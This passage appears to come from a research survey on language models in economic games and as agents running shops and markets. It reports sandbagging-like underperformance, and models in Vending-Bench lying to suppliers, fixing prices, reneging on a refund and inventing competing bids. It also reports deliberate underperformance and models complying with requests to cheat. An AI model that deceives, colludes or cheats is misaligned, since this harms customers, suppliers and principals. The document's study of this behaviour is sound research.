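That finding doesn't carry over directly to games. Almost everyone knows which answers look good on a personality questionnaire, but a one-shot dilemma has no equally obvious good answer. In the formula, noticing a test may raise φ, the weight on satisfying the tester, without changing E[h], the guess at what the tester wants. A model that thinks J and F are equally likely to please the tester would then play as it did before. An experimenter could check this by telling a model that someone will grade its move. The first version would not say how, and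 the second would hint that the grader values cooperation. If only the second version changes play, awareness of the test isn't enough to produce a demand effect in that game.

### Telling the model or disguising the game

Researchers disagree about how much a model should know about the experiment. Experimenters normally keep human subjects blind to the design, partly to reduce demand effects. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2023) argues that blinding causes a different problem when a language model simulates the subjects. The model fills in a simulated subject's past and surroundings to match the prompt, so these can change with whatever the experimenter varies, whereas a human subject's stay the same.

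They showed this with GPT-4o mini and 40 grocery products, varying each price from zero to twice the normal amount. When they raised the current price, the model also gave higher answers for what the customer had paid last time, the price of a competing product and the number of days until the product expired. Varying the price therefore changed several things at once. In a survey of about 1,000 people, willingness to buy fell as prices rose, as expected. The simulated customers' willingness to buy first rose with the price and then fell, even when the price of zero was left out.

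The same thing could happen in a game. Raising the pot from $10 to $10,000 may also change what the model infers about the other player or the purpose of the study. An experimenter can check this with the fill-in-the-blank method, asking the model at each stake who the recipient is and what the researchers want to know. If those answers change with the stake, a change in the model's gifts may not be a response to the money.

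One remedy is to add detail to the prompt. Gui and Toubia gave their simulated customers demographic profiles, which improved the results but did not fix them. Adding more detail creates another problem, because a detail in the prompt attracts attention that a real shopper might not give it. They therefore recommend telling the model what the experiment varies, which they report consistently improved simulations in every model they tested.

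But Gui and Toubia want to predict human behavior, so they can check their simulations against people. A researcher who wants to know why a model cooperates has no such benchmark, and disclosure may create the demand effect the researcher was trying to avoid. Telling the model "we vary the temptation payoff from 5 to 7" suggests that temptation is supposed to matter. Gächter and colleagues worried about the same problem if each person saw all eight of their dilemmas.

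The alternative is to disguise the game so that the model can't retrieve a known answer. Cook and colleagues disguised it as a currency exchange, among other stories, and this changed many models' offers. But a new story also adds context that could affect the offer. A currency trader has an employer, a customer and professional norms, while a player in the standard dictator game has only a pot of money to divide, so a smaller gift needn't mean that the model failed to recognize the game. Cook and colleagues don't attempt to separate the effects of prior knowledge from those of preferences. The disguise may also fail, because a capable model can recognize the same payoffs in a new story.

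De Quidt and colleagues suggest a third approach, which is to make the same request in both versions being compared. A researcher could tell the model in both the plain dictator game and the currency story that large gifts are expected. If the model had inferred that users want generosity in one and profit in the other, the shared request should bring those inferences closer together, and any remaining difference in gifts is less likely to be a demand effect. The researcher should then repeat the comparison with a request for small gifts, which doubles the number of runs but adds little expense. The larger risk is that a model that follows requests closely will give half in both versions when asked for large gifts and nothing in both when asked for small ones. The difference between the versions would then disappear whether it came from inferences about the user or from a real preference,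 and the researcher would have to try again with a weaker request.

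## Whether preferred outcomes change what models do

In game theory, a player who prefers one outcome to another has a reason to choose the move that leads to it. Experimenters can rely on this with human subjects because paying them for points gives the points value, a method called induced value. With a language model, researchers have to test whether it acts on its preferences. In some of the clearest tests, which come from outside the standard games, they first estimate which outcomes a model prefers, then offer it those outcomes and see whether its behavior changes.

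### Utilities from pairwise choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed models two short descriptions of the world at a time, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They asked which the model would prefer and allowed only the answers A and B. They presented each pair in both orders, so a habit of answering A would count as indifference.

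A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions. Mazeika and colleagues therefore treat the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model prefers x to y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It converts a gap of 0 into a probability of 50% and a gap of 1 into 84%.

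Suppose three outcomes each have a variance of 1/2, so the square root of the sum of any two variances is 1. A model picks x over y 84% of the time and y over z 69% of the time, which puts the gaps between the means at 1 and 0.5. The gap between x and z is then 1.5, so the model should pick x over z about 93% of the time. If it does so only 60% of the time, these utilities don't describe its choices. Researchers run this check on a larger scale by fitting the utilities to some pairs and predicting the choices in others.

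Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models on 500 outcomes and found that a utility function fit the preferences of more capable models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random choices would produce a cycle in 25% of triples. The larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results, which a player needs to do when it is unsure of an opponent's move.

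Some of the rankings were disturbing. GPT-4o's fitted utilities implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The danger of such a ranking depends on whether it affects anything besides the model's answers to similar questions. Mazeika and colleagues offer some evidence that it does. When they asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. But naming a painting is still stating a preference, and the answer has no consequences for the model.

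Coherence is also fairly easy to achieve. If a model consistently guesses which answer the user would approve of, its rankings will be coherent, but they will reflect the values it attributes to the user. And when the outcomes are numbers of lives saved, much of the ranking follows from knowing which number is larger.

### Offering models what they prefer

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman estimated separate rankings of outcomes for seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes covered saving people of different religions, saving people from different countries, saving animals, and political policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94% of the choices held back for testing, so the rankings were at least as coherent as the earlier work suggested.

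They then entered the models in competitions to write essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese into English. In each prompt, a sponsor promised to fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. A model wrote one entry for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. Three other language models judged each pair of entries in both orders without seeing the promised outcomes, and the majority decided the winner.

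If models work harder for what they prefer, the entry written for the high-ranked outcome should win more often. It won 51.2% of the decided comparisons, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. The table compares this result with the control experiments.

| First entry | Second entry | First entry wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
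| High-ranked outcome | Children's hospital program | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |
| Urged to do its best | Not urged | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Called "world-class" | Called "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome mentioned | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The third row is the most important control. Both entries in that comparison could win funding for the same program at a children's hospital, but one prompt ended by stressing how much the competition mattered and how well the model needed to perform. This reliably improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models could write better than they normally did, and the judges could recognize it. The second row shows that preferred outcomes didn't produce this improvement.

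Zhou and Ackerman also checked whether the preferred outcomes were too weak an incentive. Models didn't reliably win more often when the gap in utility was larger, and they did no better work when they could save 1,000 people than when nothing was at stake. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference either.

A small effect is still possible. The judges declared a tie in more than half of the 8,400 comparisons, and ties don't count toward the win rates. At the upper end of the interval, preferred outcomes would produce roughly three more wins than losses per 100 pairs. Grant abstracts came closest to showing an effect, with a win rate of 53.8%, but the interval for that task also includes 50%.

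The prompts told the models not to mention the competition and to focus solely on the task, which might also have discouraged them from thinking about the prize. But the harmful outcomes were part of the same competition setup and did make the writing worse, which counts against this explanation.

That result is harder to interpret than the others. The sponsor would fund the harmful cause only if the model's entry won, so a model that writes badly to prevent this is responding to an incentive. Zhou and Ackerman compare the behavior to sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. But they chose causes that post-training had probably taught the models to oppose, and harmful words may trigger a mild refusal wherever they appear. An experimenter could add a version in which the sponsor funds the harmful cause regardless of who wins. Writing badly would then prevent nothing, so a model that still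 did so would be reacting to the words.

The policy rankings slightly support this second explanation. Models ranked policies such as a nationwide ban on abortion and wider use of the death penalty near the bottom. If models underperform to block outcomes they rank low, they should have written worse when their entries could fund one of these policies. Zhou and Ackerman found no reliable sign of this in the policy domain.

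### Promises of money

Some users promise a model a tip for a good answer, which is closer to what experimenters offer people. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how such promises affect a model's reported motivation and its work. When Mistral 7B, a small and fairly old model, was promised money, the motivation it reported before the task rose from about 81 to 85, but its performance score fell slightly, from 5.11 to 5.01. The prospect of losing money raised reported motivation to 89 and made the replies about 4% longer, but didn't improve performance.

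The seven manipulations tested on this model also included guilt, encouragement and competition, and none reliably improved its work. The model had evidently learned that people say they are more motivated when money is at stake, but it either hadn't learned to do better work in that situation or couldn't.

Other cues in prompts sometimes help. Zhou and Ackerman's exhortations improved performance, and they cite earlier work in which emotional appeals and statements about a task's importance did too. An exhortation is an instruction about how to do the task, while a tip is only a reason to do it well, so a model trained to follow instructions could respond to exhortations and ignore tips.

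The announced incentives that had no apparent effect in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* only restated or multiplied an objective that the model already had. A model that fully pursued that objective might not react to them either, so the lack of effect is weak evidence that the model is indifferent to the objective. Operators often write such incentives into their prompts, for example by telling a model that it is graded on accuracy.

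### Choosing an outcome and working for it

A writing competition tests whether a model will work harder to get an outcome. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the model only has to pick a move, and picking F takes no more effort than picking J. A model could therefore put no extra effort into writing for a prize and still choose the move in the game that leads to the outcome it prefers.

There is some evidence that models' preferences predict their choices better than their task performance. In a 2026 study by Katarina Slama and colleagues, which Zhou and Ackerman summarize, models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Advice and refusals are choices between options, much like the questions used to estimate the preferences.

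Games add another complication, because the best move can depend on several motives at once and on how well the model plans. The model that Abels and colleagues fitted to public goods, collective-risk and shared-resource games tries to separate these. Apart from a constant scale, its utility function is

U = m·[(1 − a)·X + a·Y] − q·|X − Y| + n·E

Here X is the player's own money, Y is the partner's money and E is an environmental outcome that pays nobody. The weights m, q and n apply to money, inequality and the environment respectively, and their sizes add up to 1. The share a divides the weight on money between the two players. A player with an a of 0 is purely self-interested, and one with an a of 1/2 values the partner's money as much as their own.

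In the last round of a game, planning ahead no longer matters, and the probability of choosing an action is

P(action) = (1 − ε)·exp(s·U(action)) / Σ exp(s·U) + ε/11

The sum runs over all eleven actions, from 0 to 10 tokens. A larger s means the language model picks the best action more reliably, and ε is the share of choices made at random, like the guesses that solo tests are meant to correct for. In earlier rounds, the full model also allows for short-sightedness and habit.

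You can't tell from a single contribution whether a model is altruistic or careless. Abels and colleagues therefore used 500 versions of each game, with different returns, starting sums and environmental effects. An altruistic player contributes more when its partner gains more from each token, but a player choosing at random does not. In some public goods games, contributing helped the partner but harmed the environment, so concern for the partner favored contributing and concern for the environment favored holding back. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that different mixtures of preferences and errors can still fit the same choices.

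### Why the models earned more than predicted

An example shows why the models' answers in the separate choice tasks predicted lower earnings than the models got in the games. In the last round of a public goods game with no environmental effect, suppose each contributed token returns 0.6 tokens to the contributor and 0.8 to the partner. Contributing a token then costs the player a net 0.4 tokens and gives the partner 0.8, so a player with no concern for inequality should contribute if a is above 1/3.

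The choice tasks give an estimate of about 1/2 for *a*, which predicts that the model will contribute all 10 of its tokens. The games give an estimate near zero, at which the model contributes nothing and ends the round with 4 more tokens than predicted. Muse Glimmer and Qwen roughly followed this pattern in the public goods game, and Gemma followed it more weakly. The weight on the environment was also much lower in the games than in the choice tasks, and it was close to zero for all three models in the shared-resource game.

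Explicit instructions clearly changed what the models pursued, but the size of the change still depended on the task. When instructed to care only about money, models placed an average estimated weight of 0.98 on it in the games but 0.63 in the choice tasks. When instructed to care only about the environment, they placed an estimated weight of 0.95 on it in the choice tasks and at least 0.88 in two of the games, but only 0.42 in the shared-resource game.

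One possible reason is that the choice tasks are obviously about generosity. When a model is asked to divide money with a passive recipient, or to give some to an environmental organization, it is easy to infer which answer looks good. In a game, the other person's money and the environment compete with a score and a set of rules for influence on the model's choice.

The beneficiaries also differ. In the games, the money goes to a partner who follows a rule printed in the prompt, and the environment is represented by a number in a formula. A model that gives to a charity but not to a scripted partner may still be consistent. Abels and colleagues used only one description of each game, so their results can't separate the effect of the beneficiary from the effect of wording.

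### Reading points as incentives

A model that ranks 5 points above 3 has read the numbers correctly, but it may not work harder for 5 points or choose them in a game. Both gaps weaken the case for assuming that an outcome the model ranks higher will act as an incentive.

Without any instruction about what to value, the three models that Abels and colleagues tested mostly played for their own money. This is evidence that they pursued the stated payoffs, at least in those games. The preferences they stated were more generous than their play, so a gap between the two isn't automatically evidence of norm-following.

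Another limitation of the writing study is that its rankings compare states of the world, such as 60 people saved, while a payoff table assigns points to particular players. A closer test would first ask the model to choose between pairs of the four possible endings of the J-and-F game, such as 3 points for each player or 5 for itself and none for the other. The same model would then play a one-shot game, moving second after seeing the other player pick J, so that it faced those same two outcomes.

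If the model ranked the equal outcome higher but picked F, its ranking and its choice would differ even with the same payoffs and the same other player. If it picked J, rankings might have failed to predict choices elsewhere because the tasks were too different. The experimenter would still have to reword both questions, since a model could give the same approved answer twice.

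## Agents acting for someone else

A person who gives away 40 tokens in a dictator game gives up their own tokens, but when a language model runs a shop or haggles over a used bicycle for someone else, any money it gives away is that person's. Economists call the person or firm an agent acts for its principal. When an agent has a principal, being helpful and pursuing the payoff can be the same thing, because the principal wants a good price.

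The payoffs in the prompt and the social norms from training favor different actions when the agent deals with more than one person. Developers train chat assistants largely to help whoever is typing. In a shop, the person typing is a customer, and the owner's interests may appear only in a few lines of instructions at the top of the prompt.

Let P be the principal's money, C the customer's, and h the weight that the agent puts on the customer:

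U = P + h·C

Taking $1 off a sale that would have happened anyway moves a dollar from P to C and changes the agent's utility by h − 1. Only an agent that values a customer's dollar above its principal's would do this for the customer's sake. (An agent with an h of 0 might still give discounts of up to k dollars if turning down a polite request has a norm cost of k.)

A smaller h can explain a discount if the customer wouldn't have bought without it. In an invented example, a metal cube costs the shop $60 and a customer would pay up to $80 for it. Selling it for $50 loses the shop $10 and leaves the customer $30 better off, so an agent with an h above 1/3 prefers that to no sale. But selling it for $70 would have earned the shop $10 and still left the customer $10 better off, so preferring $50 to $70 again takes an h above 1. If the agent picked $50 because it never looked up what the cube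 cost, we learn nothing about h.

### A shop that lost money

Metal cubes were a problem in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a real deployment in 2025. For about a month, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler. The model, nicknamed Claudius, set prices, chose the stock and talked to customers on Slack. It was told in its prompt that it owned the vending machine, that its task was to generate profits, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

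Claudius lost money. Customers talked it into providing numerous discount codes, and it let others use those codes to reduce prices it had already quoted. It gave away items including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. It also offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all its customers. When one of them questioned this, it announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Its net worth fell most steeply when it bought a lot of metal cubes that were to be sold for less than they had cost.

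Anthropic suggested that training as a helpful assistant had made the model too willing to grant requests. That would explain the discounts, but not Claudius's response to a customer who offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. The shop missed a large profit and the customer went without the drink, so no positive value of h can explain the mistake. Claudius also kept charging $3 for Coke Zero next to a fridge where employees could get it free, and for a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

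An agent that makes mistakes like these will also misprice cubes. Anthropic reports that Claudius quoted prices without doing any research, which suggests ignorance of the cost as much as kindness. The discount codes are better evidence of a wish to please, because a customer had asked for each concession and Claudius needed no research to see that it would lose the shop money.

### What changed in the second phase

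In the second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the shop did much better and largely stopped having weeks with a negative profit margin. Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 replaced the old model. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, browse suppliers' websites, keep customer records and collect payment before ordering. New instructions made it check prices and delivery times before answering a request, which tended to make prices higher and delivery times longer. The shop expanded to New York and London, and another agent took over custom merchandise.

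Claudius also got a boss, an agent named Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But while Seymour refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment, it approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which, Anthropic points out, gave up revenue entirely. (These are counts, so a growing business could account for part of the rise.) Anthropic doubts that the boss helped, partly because it was the same model as Claudius, with the same blind spots.

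We would expect roughly this pattern of fewer discounts and more refunds if Claudius still wanted to please customers and had only changed how it did so. But some of the improvement came from information and procedure. An agent that stops selling at a loss once it can see its costs probably hadn't been putting a high weight on customers' money. Nobody can say how much each change contributed, because Anthropic made them over the same months, and the staff who were the customers had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals.

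They were also unusual customers. Many were trying to trick the shop for fun, and one persuaded Claudius, with no evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a colleague's suggested name for the CEO. An agent that acts on a false claim it believes hasn't shown generosity. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counted seven such vending machines, all in the offices of AI companies or firms close to the field. The range of customers has widened since then. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how the project grew into AI-run stores and cafes within a year.

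### Bargaining for colleagues

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a more controlled experiment, put agents on both sides of a market. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and in what negotiating style. Each employee then got $100 to spend and an agent with instructions based on the interview. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

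Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, although only one run counted. In two of the runs, a coin toss decided whether a person's agent was Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large given the median price of $12. The same broken folding bike, with the same buyer and seller, went for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was.

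Haiku gave away more of its principal's money than Opus did, but the $38 sale more likely reflects weaker bargaining skill than kindness. Haiku did worse as a buyer as well as a seller, and in Affonso's cooperation games Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 40% of the time, compared with about 70% for Opus 4.5. Affonso also found that cooperation in games was a poor guide to bargaining. When models played each other in games where each demands a share of a sum, their average demands stayed between 32% and 51% of the sum, regardless of how cooperative they were in other games.

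Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference to whether its items sold, what they sold for, or what it paid as a buyer. Aggressive sellers' items sold for roughly $6 more, but these people had asked for about $26 more to begin with, which accounted for nearly all of the gap. The lack of a clear effect is surprising because models told to maximize points in the one-shot games almost always defected. Anthropic doesn't think the agents ignored their instructions, because one told to talk like a down-on-his-luck cowboy did so throughout. But people chose their own instructions, whereas the models were assigned at random, and a moderate effect could easily go undetected in a market of 69 people.

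People with the weaker agent mostly couldn't tell that it was weaker. On a scale where 4 was perfectly fair, they rated Haiku's deals at 4.06 and Opus's at 4.05. Of the 28 who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 11 preferred the results of the Haiku run. A principal's satisfaction is therefore a weak test of how well an agent has served them, at least when they can't see what another agent would have obtained.

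Poor searching can cost a principal money too. Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace (2025) is a simulated market in which some agents shop for customers and others sell for businesses. The shopping agents are supposed to find the best match for a customer's request, and they are scored on what the purchase is worth to the customer, minus the price. Microsoft's researchers found that every model they tested strongly favored the first offer it received, which made a quick reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a seller as a better offer. A model that settles for the first offer serves its customer worse, though it may look easygoing.

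### Told to maximize a bank balance

Andon Labs also tests models in a simulated business. In Epoch AI's description of *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a vending machine for a simulated year and has to deal with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. Each run starts with $500, and the score is the bank balance at the end of the year, usually averaged over five runs. The objective in the prompt, which is blunter than the office shop's, is to do whatever it takes to maximize that balance.

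In a version called Arena, several models run competing machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other. They know their rivals are AIs but not which models. The table shows reported balances from both versions.

| Model | Version | Final balance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | solo | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | solo | $8,017 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | solo | $5,478 |
| GPT-5.2 | solo | $3,591 |
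| GPT-5.6 Sol | Arena, July 2026 | about $7,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Arena, July 2026 | about $7,000 |
| Kimi K3 | Arena, July 2026 | about $3,200 |

The Opus 5 and Arena figures come from TechFeed. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) gives the same $11,182 as the result of a competitive run. The other figures come from TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*, which also describes a customer who bought an expired Snickers bar from Opus 4.6 and asked for a refund. The model agreed, then decided not to pay because "every dollar matters". In Arena, Opus 4.6 fixed the price of bottled water with a rival. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 invented bids from other suppliers.

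Claudius had handed out refunds and free cubes, but its office shop differed from the simulation in the model, the instruction and whether the customers were real. The comparison therefore doesn't show that newer Claude models have stopped caring about customers. Running the simulation with the shop's milder prompt would show how much "whatever it takes" contributes. Adding a line that forbids lying and broken promises would show a principal how much of the balance depends on them.

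Comparisons between models in the same simulation are somewhat easier to interpret. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that this model still formed price cartels, but less often than its predecessors, and that the company found none of the deception or power-seeking seen in those earlier models. Opus 4.8 also earned less. At least some of that difference may reflect lower ability rather than greater honesty, because the model also did worse on Blueprint-Bench 2, a test of drawing floor plans from photographs that involves no one to deceive.

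The next release reversed the trend. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that it had a cheaper quote from a competing distributor, and planned to make a rival dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the rival's prices. It was the only model to propose price fixing in an Arena match against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations. Models instructed to make money can evidently behave very differently, even when they are successive models from one company.

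### When cooperation means a cartel

Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account of a contest between GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Kimi K3. All three models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

If customers always choose the cheapest machine and would otherwise have split evenly among the three sellers, Sol now sells three bottles for every one it would have sold at $2.15. It earns 64 cents on each, or $1.92 in total, instead of 65 cents. The agreement is a three-player prisoner's dilemma, and Sol defected. Defecting might still have been a mistake over a whole year, because the others could retaliate, but given the balances TechFeed reports for these models, the damage can't have been severe.

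Calling Sol's move "defection" is misleading about who suffered. Cooperation here means keeping prices high for customers, who aren't players in the dilemma and never agreed to it. A norm of keeping promises favors $2.15, but a norm against price fixing rules out the proposal itself. A high rate of cooperation between selling agents would therefore be poor evidence of decency. An experimenter would have to measure broken promises and collusion separately, and an agent that wanted only its principal's money might commit both, as Sol did.

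It is also unclear whether the models would treat real people this way. Models sometimes recognize a simulation and take that into account in their business decisions, a problem that Lukas Petersson, the head of Andon Labs, discussed in a talk summarized by AI Engineer (2026). A model that has worked out that a customer doesn't exist may withhold a refund simply to win, since doing so harms nobody. Andon Labs' real shops avoid this ambiguity, but the worst conduct is harder to observe there because the owners have good reason to step in before an agent cheats anyone.

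### Dishonesty on request

A principal may also want the agent to cheat. Affonso notes that delegating to AI agents increases dishonest behavior. The best-known evidence comes from experiments by Nils Köbis and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2025. In the main task, a person reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers, so reporting a 6 after rolling a 2 was profitable but dishonest. In the delegated versions, the person instructed an agent, which made the reports.

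People asked for more cheating when they could set a vague goal, such as favoring profit over accuracy, than when they had to spell out what to report. In some experiments, they wrote instructions in ordinary language for language models or human agents. The models were far more likely than the human agents to carry out instructions to cheat fully. Later papers cite compliance rates of 79% to 98% for the models and 42% for the human agents. Adding a warning to the prompt reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. Warnings worked best when they named the specific behavior forbidden in the task.

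The norm of honesty costs the principal money here, and the models mostly abandoned it. Claudius gave up money to be nice, which looks like the opposite behavior. A habit of doing what the latest request asks would explain both, whether a customer wants a discount or a principal wants a 6. The die-roll results alone can't distinguish this habit from a preference for the principal's payoff, because a request to cheat is always a request for the higher payoff. An experimenter could separate them by having the principal ask for an honest report that loses money, or for a false report of a 1.

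Opus 4.6's treatment of the Snickers customer fits the habit less well. The model agreed to the customer's refund request but then prioritized the balance. Perhaps a strong enough standing instruction can outweigh the latest request, or perhaps the newer model is better at keeping track of whom it works for.

### What people think is appropriate

Niszczota and Antoniou asked people how generous an agent ought to be with its principal's money, using a method that the economists Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber developed for measuring norms. Participants rate how socially appropriate an action is by choosing one of four answers, scored at equal intervals from −1 ("very inappropriate") to 1 ("very appropriate"). They earn a bonus if their rating of one randomly chosen action matches the most common rating in their group, so they have a reason to report what they think others consider proper, even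 if they disagree.

In the first experiment, 1,153 people in the UK rated how appropriate each of the eleven ways of dividing £10 in whole pounds was in a dictator game. Half rated the choices of a person, and the rest rated those of a language model to which the person had delegated the decision. The equal split got the highest rating in both groups, but people rated every gift from £0 to £7 as less appropriate when the model chose it. The gap was largest for a gift of £4, at 0.21, or about a third of a step on the rating scale. There was no reliable difference for gifts of £8 or more.

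People expect a model to share equally, just as they expect a person to, and judge it a little more harshly if it keeps more. But they also rated an equal split 0.20 lower when the model made it, and selfishness can't explain that difference. Some of the disapproval may be for delegating the decision. The experiment didn't include a dictator who delegated to another person, so it can't separate dislike of delegation from dislike of machines.

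The second experiment asked 1,505 people in the US how appropriate it was to reject offers in an ultimatum game. Overall, people judged rejection no less appropriate when a model did it for the responder, even though the refusal would cost that person money. They judged rejection more appropriate overall when a model made the offer, but the difference was reliable only for offers of 6 or more out of 10, not for stingy ones. It isn't clear why people found it more appropriate to refuse a generous offer from a model, but perhaps doing so seems less rude.

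These ratings describe what people think others approve of, and the raters had nothing at stake in the division. They might want something quite different from an agent that was spending their money. Niszczota and Antoniou mention a similar conflict over self-driving cars. People agree that a car should sacrifice its driver to save more lives, but they don't want to own one that would.

In Anthropic's office market, employees traded their own goods and money, but they wanted different things from Claude. One told it that it was "important to be thought of as nice and not a haggler", since the buyers and sellers were coworkers. Another wanted it to negotiate hard and start with a lowball offer. An agent that sells a snowboard at a low price may be doing its job for the first employee but would be failing the second. The price alone doesn't show whether the agent did what its principal wanted,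 because dollars may not match a principal's utilities, just as points may not match a model's.

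## Safety and reliability of agents that follow norms over payoffs

An agent that gives away its principal's money to follow a norm may be doing its job badly, or it may be avoiding a harm that the principal forgot to mention. For example, a shop owner might tell an agent to maximize profit when the agent could gain $50 by lying to a supplier. If the supplier found out, the shop would lose $500 of future business. A norm against lying makes the owner better off on average if the chance of the supplier finding out is more than 10%. An agent that knew these figures could work this out without the norm, but the owner may never have told it how much business the shop could lose.

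### Norms as protection against incomplete instructions

An agent that pursues only the stated payoff gives no weight to anything its instructions leave out. The models that lied to suppliers and fixed prices in *Vending-Bench* were pursuing the bank balance in their prompt, and a firm norm against deception would have limited the damage. Anthropic seems to want this kind of protection. It writes in *Claude's Constitution* (2026) that it wants Claude to help the people it works with or on behalf of, as well as society, while avoiding unsafe, unethical or deceptive actions, just as a person can have good values and also be extremely good at their job.

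An agent that treats breaking a norm as a fixed penalty k will break it for any gain larger than k, so the norm fails when the most money is at stake, which may also be when the harm is greatest. A developer can instead train the agent to follow a rule whatever the gain, as Anthropic does with its "hard constraints" on a few high-stakes behaviors. Anthropic writes in *Claude's new constitution* that rules can make a model more predictable and easier to test, but that a model may apply them badly in situations nobody anticipated. For most conduct, the company prefers to rely on the model's judgment, which makes the model harder for a principal to predict.

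Affonso makes a different argument for norms. He argues that models resist the temptation to exploit a partner in the last round only if they cooperate as an end in itself, not just while cooperating benefits them. Such restraint protects the partner but not necessarily the principal. For example, if Claude Opus 4.6 picks J in the tenth round of the J-and-F game and Gemini 3 Pro picks F, Claude gets 0 points and Gemini gets 5.

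The principal can still benefit if others know about the norm in advance. A supplier might offer better terms to a buyer whose agent always pays the final invoice. But the supplier needs a reason to expect the agent to behave the same way next year, and Affonso points out that no current deployment framework tracks or guarantees this. Cooperation rates have already shifted a great deal between model versions.

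Agents that pursue payoffs can be unpredictable too. Grok's cooperation changed sharply when Han and colleagues rescaled the penalties it was supposed to minimize. Instability is therefore a reason to test both kinds of agent. It counts against following norms only if agents that do so turn out to be less stable than agents that pursue payoffs.

### What a cooperator costs its principal

Take a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Suppose a share x of agents always cooperate, the rest always defect, and they meet at random. A cooperator earns 2 points when it meets another cooperator and nothing otherwise, for an average of 2x. A defector earns 3 points from a cooperator and 1 from another defector, so its average is

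3x + (1 − x) = 1 + 2x

A defector earns exactly 1 point more than a cooperator, whatever the share x of agents that cooperate. The average payoff across the population is 1 + x, so everyone earns 2 points if all cooperate and 1 if all defect. Each principal would gain by switching from a cooperating agent to a defecting one, but if they all switched, they would all be worse off than if all the agents had cooperated.

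If agents that earn more become more common, cooperation disappears. For example, if each type's share grows in proportion to its earnings, the share of cooperators falls from 1/2 to 1/3, then 1/6, then 1/21, while the average payoff falls from 1.5 to about 1.05.

Tewolde and colleagues simulated this kind of selection with their six models, starting with equal shares and making the models with higher payoffs more common over 1,000 steps. In the plain one-shot games, nearly all the models already defected. On a scale where 0% is the payoff from full defection and 100% is the payoff from full cooperation, the average payoff in these games fell from 7% to 2%. GPT-4o, the most cooperative model, died out.

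GPT-4o is an imperfect example of an agent that follows norms, because some of its cooperation was a mistake. It also had the lowest average payoff when the researchers added repetition, mediation or contracts. In a one-shot dilemma, though, an agent that cooperates loses the same 1 point whether it is following a norm or confused.

This is why Tewolde and colleagues doubt that prosocial prompts or fine-tuning are enough. Both depend on users or developers wanting their agents to be decent, and both work against the pressure to earn more. But the simulation assumes agents spread according to their payoffs alone. Businesses also care about lawsuits and their reputation. And a developer that trains a norm into a popular model makes a large share of the market's agents more cooperative at once.

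Some evidence suggests that other agents take advantage of a generous model. In the games with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 received an average payoff of 56% and Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning received 114%, where 100% is the payoff from full cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts, although its payoff varied widely between games. Because of this generosity, Claude did worse even on the objective stated in the prompt. Its payoff rose to 80% after selection had reduced the share of models that occasionally defected.

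### Making cooperation pay

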